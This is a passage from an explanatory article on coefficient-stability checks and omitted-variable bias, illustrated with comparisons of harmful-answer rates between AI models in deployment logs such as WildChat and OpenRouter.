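# Stable effect estimates across nested confounder sets as a check on hidden confounding in AI deployment logs

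## Confounding, adjustment and deployment logs

A stability check is an informal test for hidden bias in non-experimental data, and economists use it often. An analyst estimates the effect of one thing on another several times, adjusting for more background differences between the groups each time. If the estimate hardly changes, the analyst concludes that adjusting for unmeasured differences probably wouldn't change it much either.

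Anyone who keeps records of a deployed AI system can use this argument to study, for example, whether a new model gives harmful answers more often than the old one. Users mostly choose their own model, and those who choose one may ask for different things from those who choose the other. A higher rate of harmful answers could therefore come from the model or from its users. Analysts hope to separate these explanations by checking whether the estimate stays stable as they adjust for more confounders.

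### Comparing without an experiment

The *treatment* is the variable whose effect the analyst wants to know, and the *outcome* is what the treatment might change. In a comparison of two models, each answer is one observation. The treatment is which model produced the answer (1 for the new model, 0 for the old), and the outcome is whether the answer is harmful (1 if harmful, 0 if not).

Each prompt has two possible outcomes, Y¹ if the new model answers and Y⁰ if the old one does. Loh and Vansteelandt (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation*, write the average effect as E(Y¹) − E(Y⁰), where E is the average over the whole population. Here, that is the harm rate if the new model had answered every logged prompt, minus the harm rate if the old model had answered every one. We can't observe this difference directly, because each prompt went to only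 one model and so has only one observed outcome.

The obvious substitute is to compare the answers the new model gave with the answers the old model gave. This would work if a coin flip had decided which model each user got, because the two groups of users would then differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the data grow. Without the coin flip, there may be *confounders*, factors that influence both the treatment received and the outcome. In a medical example, Loh and Vansteelandt reanalyse data on critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. If doctors reserved the catheter for the sickest patients, those with catheters would die more often even if the catheter did no harm.

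*Adjustment* is the usual remedy. The analyst compares equally sick patients with and without the catheter, then averages those comparisons over all degrees of sickness. Regression does this for many background variables (*covariates*) at once, but it assumes a simple form, usually a straight line, for how each one relates to the outcome. The covariates that the analyst holds fixed make up the *adjustment set*. The catheter data contain 72 covariates, but an adjustment set of any size leaves out a confounder that nobody recorded, which is called a *hidden confounder*. Covariates also have to predate the treatment, because holding fixed something that the treatment changed, such as how long a conversation went on after the model's first answer, can create a bias where there was none.

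### What a deployment log holds

A *deployment log* records real use of an AI system, including the prompts, the answers, the model version, and whatever the operator stores about the user and the session. Most logs are private, but Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released one, *WildChat*, that researchers can inspect. They put two free chatbots online, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4, and did not require users to open an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected a little over a million conversations from users who consented. Each conversation comes with timestamps, the model version, the user's country and state, a hashed (scrambled) IP address, and the browser's request headers, which include the browser version and the languages it accepts. The log offers an analyst few other covariates outside the text itself.

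A *grader*, which may be a person or another model, has to add any "harmful" labels to the log afterwards, and graders disagree. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity classifiers over WildChat. At least one of them flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns, but both flagged only 2.50%.

It is also not always clear who the users are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which draws on a larger later release of WildChat, counts each hashed IP address as one user, after excluding addresses that looked like shared networks, such as those that appeared in more than three countries. This removed 3,099 addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations. The researchers still treat their user-level results with caution. An analyst can only roughly compare the same person's conversations with two different models.

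Some logs contain no text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. The records give the time, model, token counts, delays and tool use. They also give the user's region, based on the billing address. An automatic classifier labelled the kind of task for about 0.25% of prompts. The paper describes the data as observational, since users selected the model for every request.

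A single log can mix treatments that users chose with treatments assigned at random. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a public collection of a million conversations from a website with three chat pages. Visitors picked the models on two of the pages, and the site drew two anonymous models at random on the third. A comparison of models that pools all three pages is therefore only partly randomized.

When users can choose a model, their choice depends partly on what they want to do with it. Roleplay makes up about 52% of the traffic to openly downloadable models on OpenRouter, while Anthropic's Claude models accounted for more than 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period. Aubakirova and colleagues think that weaker content filters partly explain why roleplayers choose the open models. This preference complicates safety comparisons, because some people who want content that filters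 block will choose the models with the weakest filters.

Users also sort themselves among a single company's models. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Economic Index that paying users of Claude.ai chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The gap was wider between individual occupations, with Opus used for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. Some people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) described using a lighter or faster model for low-stakes personal matters and a stronger one for work. Even without any bad intent, such choices give two models in the same log different mixes of users and tasks, and the few covariates in the log may not capture the difference.

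### Two models that behave alike

In an invented example, an operator runs an old model and a new one with equal traffic. Some users are seeking harmful material, and the rest are ordinary users. The two models behave identically towards each kind of user, but more of the harm-seekers have moved to the new model, perhaps because of a rumour that it was easier to fool.

| | Old model | New model |
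|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to ordinary users | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers to users seeking harm | 5% | 5% |
| Share of traffic from users seeking harm | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful answers in the whole log | 0.198% | 0.59% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the top two. For the new model it is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, and for the old one 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%. The gap is only 0.392 percentage points, but because harmful answers are rare, a dashboard would show the new model producing them about three times as often, even though the true effect of switching models is zero.

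If the log recorded what each user wanted, adjusting for it would remove the false gap between the models. Harm-seekers are 6% of the combined traffic, so if each model had answered everybody, its rate of harmful answers would have been 0.94 × 0.1% + 0.06 × 5% = 0.394%. (This rate is close to the false gap only by coincidence.) The adjusted difference between the models is therefore zero. Logs don't record what users wanted, so user intent is a hidden confounder here.

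Real logs contain small groups of users who account for a lot of harmful output. Zhao and colleagues counted the uses of seven well-known *jailbreaks*, prompts that people share to get past a model's safety training. In WildChat, 211 users sent these prompts 3,903 times in total, and at least one of the two classifiers flagged the answer in 62% of cases. The log has more than 200,000 IP addresses, so if a few hundred such users changed their preferred model, the harm rate would shift noticeably while overall traffic would barely change.

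### The omitted variable bias formula

*Omitted variable bias* is the error in an estimated effect that comes from leaving a confounder out, and for linear regression there is an exact formula for it. Let Y be the outcome, D the treatment, X the measured covariates and Z the hidden confounder. The regression the analyst would like to run is

Y = τD + βX + γZ + error,

where τ (tau) is the effect of interest. Since Z is missing, the analyst has to regress Y on D and X alone. To see what comes out, split Z into a part that follows D and X and a part that does not:

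Z = δD + ψX + remainder.

Least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with D and X, so it only adds noise. Put the second equation into the first, and the coefficient on D becomes τ + γδ. The analyst wanted τ, and so

bias = γ × δ.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes the bias from an omitted confounder as its "impact times its imbalance". The impact, γ, is how much the outcome differs between people who differ by one unit on the confounder but are alike in treatment and covariates. The imbalance, δ, is how much the confounder differs between treated and untreated people with the same covariates. If either is zero, the confounder causes no bias.

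In the two-model example both are simple differences between percentages. Seeking harm raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 5%, so the impact is 0.049. Harm-seekers are 10% of one model's traffic and 2% of the other's, so the imbalance is 0.08. Multiply, and

0.049 × 0.08 = 0.00392,

or 0.392 percentage points, which is the whole of the false gap.

The formula needs the regression of the confounder on the treatment, which here means comparing harm-seekers' share of each model's prompts. It is easy to reverse this and compare how often harm-seekers and ordinary users pick the new model, a mistake Cinelli and Hazlett warn about. If the two models receive equal traffic, the new model gets 83% of harm-seekers' prompts and 48% of ordinary users' prompts, a difference of about 35 points. Using that difference would give a bias of 1.7 points, more than four times too large.

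The formula is useful even when nobody can measure the confounder, because people can still debate whether the two numbers it requires are plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, in which people who had been physically injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A sceptic might object that people in the village centre were injured more often and also held different views. Suppose the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre. Living there would then have to raise the index by about 0.4 to account for the whole difference, which is hard to believe in small and fairly uniform villages.

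The formula also depends on the measured covariates, because *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the imbalance that matters is what remains after adjusting for everything observed. If all harm-seekers came from one country and all ordinary users came from others, holding country fixed would remove the imbalance, even without data on users' intentions. If both kinds of user live in the same country, the mix of the two can still differ between the models within that country. We cannot tell from the log alone how much of the hidden confounder the measured covariates capture.

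### Adding controls column by column

*Nested confounder sets* are a sequence of adjustment sets, each containing the one before it. The first might be empty, the second might contain the user's country, and the third might contain country and language. Analysts usually build the sequence upwards, in whatever order seems natural. In *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators* (2020), Loh and Vansteelandt build it downwards, starting from all the measured covariates and dropping, at each step, the one whose removal changes the estimate least. They use the sequence to find the smallest set at which the estimate has stabilised, rather than to check for hidden confounding.

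In the *stability check*, analysts judge hidden confounding by how far the effect estimate moves across the nested confounder sets. *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (2022) lists "coefficient stability" and "robustness check" as names for this practice and describes it as common in econometrics. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018), in *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left*, call it the "coefficient comparison test", but add that researchers seldom run an actual test and typically just compare the columns of a regression table by eye.

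Pei and colleagues print a typical regression table, which estimates how much an extra year of schooling adds to the wages of 1,773 American men. Wages are in logarithms, so an estimate of 0.06 means roughly 6% more pay per hour. Every column adjusts for work experience, race, place of residence and a test score, and the later columns also adjust for indicators of family background.

| | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) | (5) |
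|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a year of schooling | 0.0609 | 0.0596 | 0.0608 | 0.0603 | 0.0591 |
| Standard error | 0.0059 | 0.0060 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0060 |
| Mother's education | | yes | | | yes |
| Library card at age 14 | | | yes | | yes |
| Height | | | | yes | yes |

Columns (1), (2) and (5) form a nested sequence, as do (1), (3), (5) and (1), (4), (5). The estimate never changes by more than 0.002. Many readers would take this as support for the 6% figure.

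Published papers often treat stable estimates as evidence against hidden confounding. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, collected 76 results from 27 well-cited papers in leading economics journals, all of which relied on stable coefficients because their controls were imperfect. Oster quotes one paper's remark that it is "reassuring that the estimates are very similar" with and without the extra controls. Political scientists also seem to rely mainly on this check. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 non-experimental papers from the field's top three general journals in 2017 and found four with a formal analysis of hidden confounding that went beyond trying different sets of controls.

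Loh and Vansteelandt explain the intuition behind this check with a thought experiment. An analyst receives data from a randomized trial of an AIDS treatment without being told that it was randomized. The estimated effect stays about the same whatever the analyst adjusts for. As the analyst adds more covariates and the estimate still doesn't change much, the analyst grows more confident that treatment was as good as random. Loh and Vansteelandt then tried this on data from an actual AIDS trial, and the estimates did stay roughly level.

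Pei and colleagues note that adding a *measured* covariate changes the estimate by that covariate's impact times its imbalance. The formula therefore describes both the movement between columns and the bias that remains in the last column. The table shows only the movement due to recorded variables, while the analyst cares about the remaining bias.

Now go back to the operator with two models. Say the log holds a million answers from each, with the user's country, browser language and the hour of the day, and say that none of these has anything to do with who is seeking harm. The operator's table would look something like this (the figures in the first row are invented, apart from the 0.392 in column 1):

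| | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model minus old, harmful answers in percentage points | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| Standard error | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Country | | yes | yes | yes |
| Browser language | | | yes | yes |
| Hour of day | | | | yes |

The gap is more than forty times its standard error and stays stable across the columns, although the true effect is zero. The estimates from the AIDS trial were also stable, but there randomization had already dealt with the confounders. Agreement across the columns therefore does not, by itself, rule out hidden confounding.

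## What it means when an estimate moves or stays still

The stability check rests on an argument that analysts rarely write out. In full it runs:

1. The estimate did not move when the analyst added measured covariates.
2. Movement measures the confounding that the added covariates removed, so they removed very little.
3. Hidden confounders resemble the measured ones.
4. Therefore little hidden confounding remains.

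The check assumes that hidden confounders, which nobody recorded, resemble the measured ones. Economists formalize this assumption as *proportional selection*, a known ratio between how strongly hidden and measured confounders are related to treatment. Even if this assumption holds, the check can fail, because telling whether an estimate has moved is harder than it looks, and movement doesn't always measure how much confounding was removed.

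### What the movement contains

Take two regressions of an outcome Y on a treatment D. The smaller one adjusts for a set of covariates S, and the larger one adjusts for S and one more covariate, W:

Y = a₁D + (terms for S) + error

Y = a₂D + bW + (terms for S) + error

The smaller regression leaves out W, so the omitted variable bias formula gives

a₁ − a₂ = b × d.

Here b is the impact of W and d is its imbalance after adjusting for S. The analyst can compute both, because W is in the data.

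Now write each estimate as the true effect plus a bias, so that a₁ = τ + B₁ and a₂ = τ + B₂. Subtract one from the other and the true effect drops out:

a₁ − a₂ = B₁ − B₂.

The movement is the net bias that W removed. It doesn't determine B₂, the bias remaining in the larger regression, which is what the analyst wants to know. If B₁ and B₂ rise by the same amount and τ falls by that amount, both estimates stay the same. For example, an estimate of 0.39 in both columns is equally consistent with a true effect of 0.39 and no bias, or a true effect of zero and a bias of 0.39.

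If country is unrelated to both intent and model choice, its imbalance is zero, so adjusting for it doesn't move the estimate of the operator with two models. The confounding from intent remains. Within Brazil, for example, harm-seekers still send 10% of the new model's prompts and 2% of the old one's, so the false gap is still 0.049 × 0.08, or 0.39 percentage points. The same is true within every other country, and within each browser language if language is equally irrelevant.

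Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Exogeneity and Robustness*, prove that adding a covariate leaves a linear regression estimate unchanged only when one of two conditions holds. The new covariate must be uncorrelated with the treatment, given the covariates already in the regression (d = 0), or uncorrelated with the outcome, given those covariates and the treatment (b = 0). Either condition can hold even if the existing covariates don't adequately control for confounding.

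The change in an estimate from one column to the next can mislead even about the influence of the measured covariates, because it can depend on the order in which the analyst adds them. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, points out that this happens whenever the added covariates are correlated with each other. If country and language carry nearly the same information, whichever one the analyst adds first will produce most of the change, and the other will look irrelevant. Gelbach instead uses the omitted variable bias formula to divide the total change, from the smallest regression to the largest, among the covariates in a way that doesn't depend on their order.

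### Disagreement is evidence, agreement much less so

An adjustment set is *sufficient* if adjusting for it removes all the confounding and creates no new bias. If two sets are both sufficient, adjusting for either one estimates the true effect, so in a large sample the two estimates must agree. If they differ by more than chance would allow, at least one of the sets is not sufficient, although the difference alone doesn't show which.

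A stable estimate doesn't show that the adjustment sets are sufficient, because two insufficient sets can give the same wrong answer. *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* gives a small artificial example in which the true effect is 1. The analyst has a mistaken causal diagram, under which three nested adjustment sets with one, two and three covariates wrongly appear sufficient. All three give exactly 1.25. The error becomes visible only when the analyst adds a fourth set, containing all seven eligible covariates, which gives 1. Under a different mistaken diagram, every set that appears sufficient gives 1.5, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

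The same paper includes a theorem showing that this kind of false agreement requires a coincidence if the sets together include every relevant variable. A hidden confounder is in none of the sets, so the theorem doesn't help the operator check for one.

Many matching estimates can also amount to fewer checks than they seem to, because regressions that share most of their covariates and all of their data tend to agree whether or not they are right. The paper's real data are 853 measurements of proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, where the accepted causal diagram allowed up to 419 adjustment sets for a single effect. For 30 of the 36 effects examined, the estimated number of independent comparisons among the sets was one.

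### How much movement is too much

Estimates always move a little, so saying that one "did not move" requires a standard. Lu and White (2014) warn in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics* that robustness checks, as economists usually run them, are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that an estimate is valid. They propose a formal test modelled on one from Hausman (1978). It checks whether two or more estimates that should agree under the analyst's assumptions differ by more than sampling error alone would explain.

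For that the analyst needs the standard error of the *difference*, which the usual table leaves out. It comes from

Var(a₁ − a₂) = Var(a₁) + Var(a₂) − 2 Cov(a₁, a₂).

Two regressions on the same data have nearly the same sampling errors, so their estimates have a large covariance, and the difference between them can be far more precise than either estimate. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, illustrates this with estimates of 0 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 1. They appear to agree because 1.5 lies inside the 95% confidence interval around 0. If the estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.41, and the difference is consistent with sampling error. If their correlation is 0.9, that standard error falls to 0.45, and the difference is more than three standard errors.

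Whether a change between two estimates is statistically significant depends on how correlated the estimates are. In the wage regressions of Pei and colleagues, the estimated effect of a year of schooling fell from 0.0609 in the first column to 0.0591 in the last, with standard errors of about 0.006. The change is less than a third of a standard error, so it looks negligible. If the correlation between the two estimates were 0.9, the change would be only 0.7 standard errors of the difference. If the correlation were 0.99, which is quite possible when two regressions share all their data and most of their covariates, the change would be 2.1 standard errors of the difference, enough to reject equality at the usual 5% level. Readers can't tell which case applies by comparing the columns, because the columns don't give the correlation.

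In a log with millions of answers, almost any movement will be statistically detectable, including movements too small to matter. Prallon therefore proposes a "robustness radius", the smallest distance b for which the data do not reject the claim that all the alternative estimates would lie within b of the main one if there were no sampling error. Lu and White's test is the case where b is zero. Prallon applies the measure to a study of wages. One of the study's main estimates is that discretionary pay-setting lowers wages by 0.077 on the study's scale, and reasonable changes in weights and definitions give figures between 0.064 and 0.076. The test with b at zero rejects the claim that the estimates differ only by sampling error, but the radius is 0.012, about 16% of the main estimate, which most readers would call fairly robust. Prallon intends the radius mainly for minor modelling choices,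 and cautions that checks of this kind have limited power to measure bias beyond the regressions researchers can run.

The usefulness of a formal test also depends on which covariates go into it. Lu and White advise adding covariates that are independent of the treatment once the analyst has adjusted for the core ones, and Chen and Pearl object to this advice. Such covariates have an imbalance of zero, so adding them can't move the estimate, and the test will pass (apart from false alarms) however much confounding there is. This happens, for example, when an operator compares two models that are used equally at all hours and adds the hour of the day as a covariate.

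Epidemiologists have a rougher standard, the *change-in-estimate rule*. They compute the percentage by which the estimate changes when they add a covariate, |a₁ − a₂| / |a₁|, and treat the covariate as a confounder if the change reaches a threshold, usually 10%. According to a survey that Chen and Pearl cite, 15% of papers in major epidemiology journals chose covariates by a rule of this type. The same threshold could be used to define "hardly moved" in a stability check, but the rule is meant for selecting measured confounders.

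The 10% threshold has no particular justification. Lee (2014), in *Is a Cutoff of 10% Appropriate for the Change-in-Estimate Criterion*, simulated data in which the added covariate was pure random noise, and recorded the change in the estimate that only one simulation in twenty exceeded. That change was 38.79% with 500 observations, a weak effect and a noisy outcome, but 0.04% with 10,000 observations, a stronger effect and less noise. An analyst using a 10% threshold would often mistake noise for a confounder in the first case, and in the second would ignore changes up to 250 times larger than chance plausibly explains.

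Lee suggests finding the threshold for each dataset by adding random covariates and seeing how far they move the estimate. For a survey of 4,611 Americans, the threshold was 0.18%. The 10% rule can leave out covariates that have a large combined effect. In this survey, the estimated difference in lung function between physically active and inactive people was 458 before adjustment. The rule selected age, sex and marital status, and adjusting for them reduced the difference to 142. Five more covariates, such as education and body mass index, each fell short of 10%, but adjusting for them as well reduced it to 79.

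Percentage changes are also a problem when the effect is close to zero, as it may well be when two versions of a model are about equally safe. If the gap between them shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 percentage points, it has changed by 50%, but the change hardly matters. For rare harms it makes more sense to set in advance how many percentage points the estimate would have to move to change a decision.

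### Movement without confounding

Chen and Pearl trace the stability argument to the false assumption that adding covariates can reduce bias but never create it. An estimate can move a long way when there was no confounding to remove, so movement is not necessarily a sign that bias has fallen.

An estimate can move even without confounding, most simply because the analyst has adjusted for a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment has its effect. Suppose the operator assigns the two models by coin flip, so there is no confounding. Half of the new model's answers come in long conversations, compared with a tenth of the old model's, because the new model keeps people talking. Harmful answers make up 1% of answers in long conversations and 0.2% in short ones, whichever model is answering. The new model's overall rate is then 0.6% and the old one's is 0.28%, a real effect of 0.32 points.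 Adjusting for conversation length reduces the estimate to zero. An analyst who thought the adjustment had removed confounding would wrongly conclude that the new model produces no more harmful answers than the old one.

Conversation length is a natural control in log data, so the risk is practical. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people vote on chatbot answers, includes a version of its stability calculation that leaves out the controls for conversation features, because these features can depend on the model's earlier answers.

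A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. Holding it fixed creates an association between its causes even if they were otherwise unrelated. In Chen and Pearl's example, salary rises with both education and height. Among people with high salaries, a short person is more likely to be well educated than a tall one, although height and education are unrelated in the population as a whole.

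Using only covariates from before the treatment doesn't exclude colliders, because a collider can predate the treatment too. For example, a log might record who joined the operator's beta programme. Some people join because they love new releases, and they tend to pick the new model. Others join because they hope to get around the content filters, and they get more harmful answers from either model. If the two motives are unrelated, the unadjusted comparison of the models is unbiased. But among beta members, those who don't care about new releases are more likely to have joined to get around the filters, and more likely to be using the old model. Adjusting for membership therefore makes the new model look safer than it is. Statisticians call this *M-bias*, after the shape of the causal diagram.

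Chen and Pearl simulated this structure 100,000 times, with 1,000 observations each time. The regression without the collider matched the true effect in 94.98% of trials, about the 95% expected from a test at the 5% level. Adding the collider shifted the estimate in every trial. The collider was correlated with both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment didn't affect it, so it looked like a confounder by the usual rules of thumb.

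Something similar seems to have happened in the immune-cell data. The robustness test rejected agreement among the estimates for two of the 36 effects, those of the protein PKA on the proteins Erk and Akt. In an alternative diagram of the cell, PKA and Erk both influence Akt. Akt is then a collider when the analyst estimates the effect of PKA on Erk, and Erk is a mediator when the analyst estimates the effect of PKA on Akt. If that diagram is right, the estimates disagreed because some adjustment sets wrongly included Akt or Erk.

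### Instruments, which amplify bias

An *instrument* is a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Adjusting for an instrument makes any bias from hidden confounding worse. If there is no hidden confounding, the estimate becomes less precise but doesn't otherwise change.

Return to the two models, with the harm-seekers who favour the new one, and change one detail. The new model launched earlier in half of the world (by traffic), where it now gives 80% of the answers, compared with 20% elsewhere. Harm-seekers are equally common in both halves, so location is an instrument. It explains 36% of the variance in which model gives the answer. When the operator adjusts for location, this harmless variation disappears from the comparison, while all of the variation due to users' intentions remains. The imbalance of harm-seekers between the models, once 0.08,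 becomes

0.08 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.125,

and the false gap grows from 0.39 to 0.049 × 0.125, or 0.61 percentage points.

The adjusted estimate is worse, but its movement is a sign of a hidden confounder, because location would not have moved the gap at all without one. Another of Chen and Pearl's simulations included a hidden confounder that none of the compared regressions could remove. The test detected the problem in 80.40% of trials when the added covariate affected the treatment, but in only 5.07%, about its false-alarm rate, when the added covariate had no remaining link to the treatment. So a stable estimate is better evidence against hidden confounding if some of the added covariates strongly influenced which model people used. Stability under covariates like browser language, which may have little to do with model choice, is much weaker evidence.

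Analysts can also adjust for an instrument without noticing. For example, they might drop users who had no access to the new model, because those users never had a choice to make. Epidemiologists call this exposure potential restriction. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* explains that if the reason for having no access is an instrument, the restriction can amplify whatever confounding is left.

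Real covariates are seldom pure instruments. A variable that strongly predicts the treatment can also have its own link with the outcome, which makes it a confounder that behaves partly like an instrument. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure as a novel approach* warns epidemiologists that adjusting for such variables can move an estimate through bias amplification, though it adds that the practical size of the problem is still debated. Adjusting for one removes the bias it caused but enlarges the bias from confounders that are still hidden, so the change in the estimate between columns is the net of the two effects.

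### Odds ratios move by themselves

Researchers with a yes-or-no outcome often use logistic regression, which gives *odds ratios* instead of the differences in rates discussed so far. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it. An odds ratio can change when the analyst adds a covariate, even in a perfect randomized experiment.

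Suppose that an experiment covers two equally large groups of prompts, hard and easy, and assigns the treatment at random within each.

| | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Easy prompts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 |
| All prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.44 |

For the hard prompts, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 with the treatment and 0.5/0.5 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 9. For the easy prompts, the odds are 1 and 1/9, and the ratio is again 9. Over all prompts, the risks average 0.7 and 0.3, and the odds ratio is (0.7/0.3) / (0.3/0.7) = 5.44. Adjusting for difficulty therefore raises the estimate from 5.44 to 9, although difficulty is perfectly balanced and there is no bias to remove. The risk difference is 0.4 for hard prompts, for easy prompts and overall.

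Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible*. The Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event, has the same property. *Bias and Sensitivity Analysis When Estimating Treatment Effects from the Cox Model* shows that leaving out a perfectly balanced covariate shifts the model's estimate.

The shift from non-collapsibility is small if the outcome is rare in every group, but can be larger if it is rare only overall. For example, in a randomized comparison, 6% of traffic might come from harm-seekers, and the old model might give harmful answers to 5% of their prompts and 0.1% of everyone else's, as before. If the new model triples the odds of a harmful answer for both kinds of user, the odds ratio for the whole log is 2.81, and adjusting for intent would raise it to 3. The gap would be wider with a group whose prompts succeed more than half the time, like the users of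 well-known jailbreaks in WildChat. Even an odds ratio that stays still is ambiguous, because the rise from non-collapsibility can offset a fall from removing confounding. The simplest solution is to run the stability check on differences in rates.

### Stillness with confounding

An estimate can also stay still because biases cancel. When an analyst adds several covariates in one step, the estimate moves by the sum of each covariate's impact times its imbalance in the remaining comparison, and these products can have opposite signs. If one strong confounder biases the estimate up by 0.3 points and another biases it down by 0.3, adding both at once leaves the estimate unchanged.

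*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example with two yes-or-no covariates, X₁ and X₂. Each of their four combinations describes a quarter of the population. The treatment has no effect on anyone, but both the chance of receiving it and the average outcome depend on the covariates.

| X₁ | X₂ | Chance of treatment | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
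| 0 | 1 | 3/10 | −3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/10 | −4/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 9/10 | −7/6 |

The average outcome is −1 among both the treated and the untreated, so the unadjusted estimate is zero, which happens to be correct. The estimate is 0.096 after adjusting for X₁ alone, 0.333 after adjusting for X₂ alone, and zero after adjusting for both. An analyst who adjusts for both covariates at once will see no change and may conclude that neither is a confounder. An analyst who has measured only X₂ will see the estimate move from 0 to 0.333 and will probably trust the adjusted figure, even though the unadjusted one is correct.

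The method that Brockschmidt and colleagues propose scores how strongly each recorded covariate confounds an estimate. It averages the change in bias from adding a covariate over all possible orders of adding the covariates. In this example, X₁ and X₂ would receive scores of about 0.12 with opposite signs, so the scores would identify both as confounders. The paper acknowledges that in other cases a covariate's own contributions can cancel, leaving it with a score of zero. However, the method measures bias against the estimate that adjusts for every *recorded* covariate and assumes that estimate is correct, so it doesn't account for hidden confounders.

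Exact cancellation is a coincidence, and Chen and Pearl's theorems exclude it for that reason. Partial cancellation doesn't require a coincidence, and a stability check only requires the movement to be small. Adjusting for a measured confounder can even amplify the remaining bias by as much as it removes. In the example with the early launch, suppose that the automatic grader is also stricter in the languages of the early-launch countries, so that the share of answers it labels harmful is 0.37 percentage points higher there, whichever model wrote them. Those countries supply 80% of the new model's traffic and 20% of the old one's, which adds 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.22 points to the false gap. The unadjusted gap is therefore 0.39 + 0.22 = 0.61 points. Adjusting for location removes the 0.22 and amplifies the 0.39 to 0.61. The estimate is then 0.61 points both before and after adjusting for a real and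 sizeable confounder, while the true difference between the models is still zero.

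## Inferring hidden bias from coefficient movement

The stability check assumes that hidden confounders resemble the measured ones, but regression theory gives no reason to expect this. Economists have therefore tried to state the assumption precisely enough to calculate with it.

Oster traces the idea to *Efficiency Wages Reconsidered*, a 1990 paper by Murphy and Topel, and to a 2005 paper by Altonji, Elder and Taber on whether Catholic schools are effective. Families choose these schools, so the pupils may differ from other pupils in ways that no survey records. Economists call the relationship between the treatment and the measured confounders "selection on observables", and the relationship between the treatment and the hidden confounders "selection on unobservables". Altonji and colleagues calculated how strong selection on unobservables would have to be, relative to selection on observables,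 to explain an entire estimated effect. They suggested treating a result as robust if this ratio is above 1, since hidden confounders would have to matter more than the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

Their calculation for linear regression is valid only if the true effect is zero, and it assumes that the measured and hidden variables together would predict the outcome perfectly. Oster removed both restrictions in a 2019 journal article. Demand for such a method was large. In a working-paper version, Oster reviewed the non-experimental papers that three leading economics journals published in 2012 and found that 75% of them tried different sets of controls.

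### The formula

Oster's method combines the measured confounders into a single index, weighting each by its effect on the outcome, and combines the hidden ones into a second index the same way. *Delta* is the slope from regressing the treatment on the hidden index, divided by the slope from regressing it on the measured index. (This is not the δ used for imbalance in the omitted variable bias formula.) Proportional selection means assuming a value for delta, because it can't be estimated from the data.

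The method also uses *R-squared*, the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains. Let a₁ and R₁ be the estimate and R-squared from the short regression, which leaves out the controls, and let a₂ and R₂ be those from the long regression, which includes them. Rmax, the maximum R-squared, is what a regression with the hidden confounders as well would reach. Then

adjusted effect ≈ a₂ − delta × (a₁ − a₂) × (Rmax − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁).

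The last fraction compares how much of the outcome the hidden confounders would explain with how much the measured ones explained. If the two amounts are equal and delta is 1, adding the hidden confounders would move the estimate as far as adding the measured ones did, and in the same direction.

Suppose that adding controls lowers an estimate from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises R-squared from 0.10 to 0.30. With delta and Rmax both set to 1, the adjusted effect is

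0.45 − 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.20 = 0.275.

The effect shrinks but stays positive. Now suppose that the estimate moves just as little, but R-squared rises only to 0.11. The adjusted effect becomes

0.45 − 0.05 × 0.89 / 0.01 = −4.0.

A movement of 0.05 is reassuring in the first case because the controls explained a fifth of the outcome's variance. In the second case they explained only a hundredth, so they were a poor test of how much the remaining variables might move the coefficient.

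Oster illustrates the same point with wages and education. In the example, education has no effect on wages, and ability has two unrelated components, one of which varies much more between people than the other. A researcher who can measure and control for only the less variable component will see a fairly stable estimate. But most of the bias will remain, because that component explains little of the variation in wages.

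In the operator's table from the two-model example, adding all the controls changed neither the estimate nor R-squared. The formula therefore gives zero divided by zero, and the table contains no information about hidden confounding that the formula could use.

Researchers rarely looked at R-squared before Oster's paper. Of the 27 papers in Oster's collection that relied on stable coefficients, only two mentioned how much of the outcome their controls explained. Coefficient movement is a poor substitute for R-squared, because similar changes in the estimate can come with very different changes in R-squared. Among results where the estimate changed by 8% to 12%, the rise in R-squared ranged from 0.034 to 0.156.

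### When the formula is only approximate

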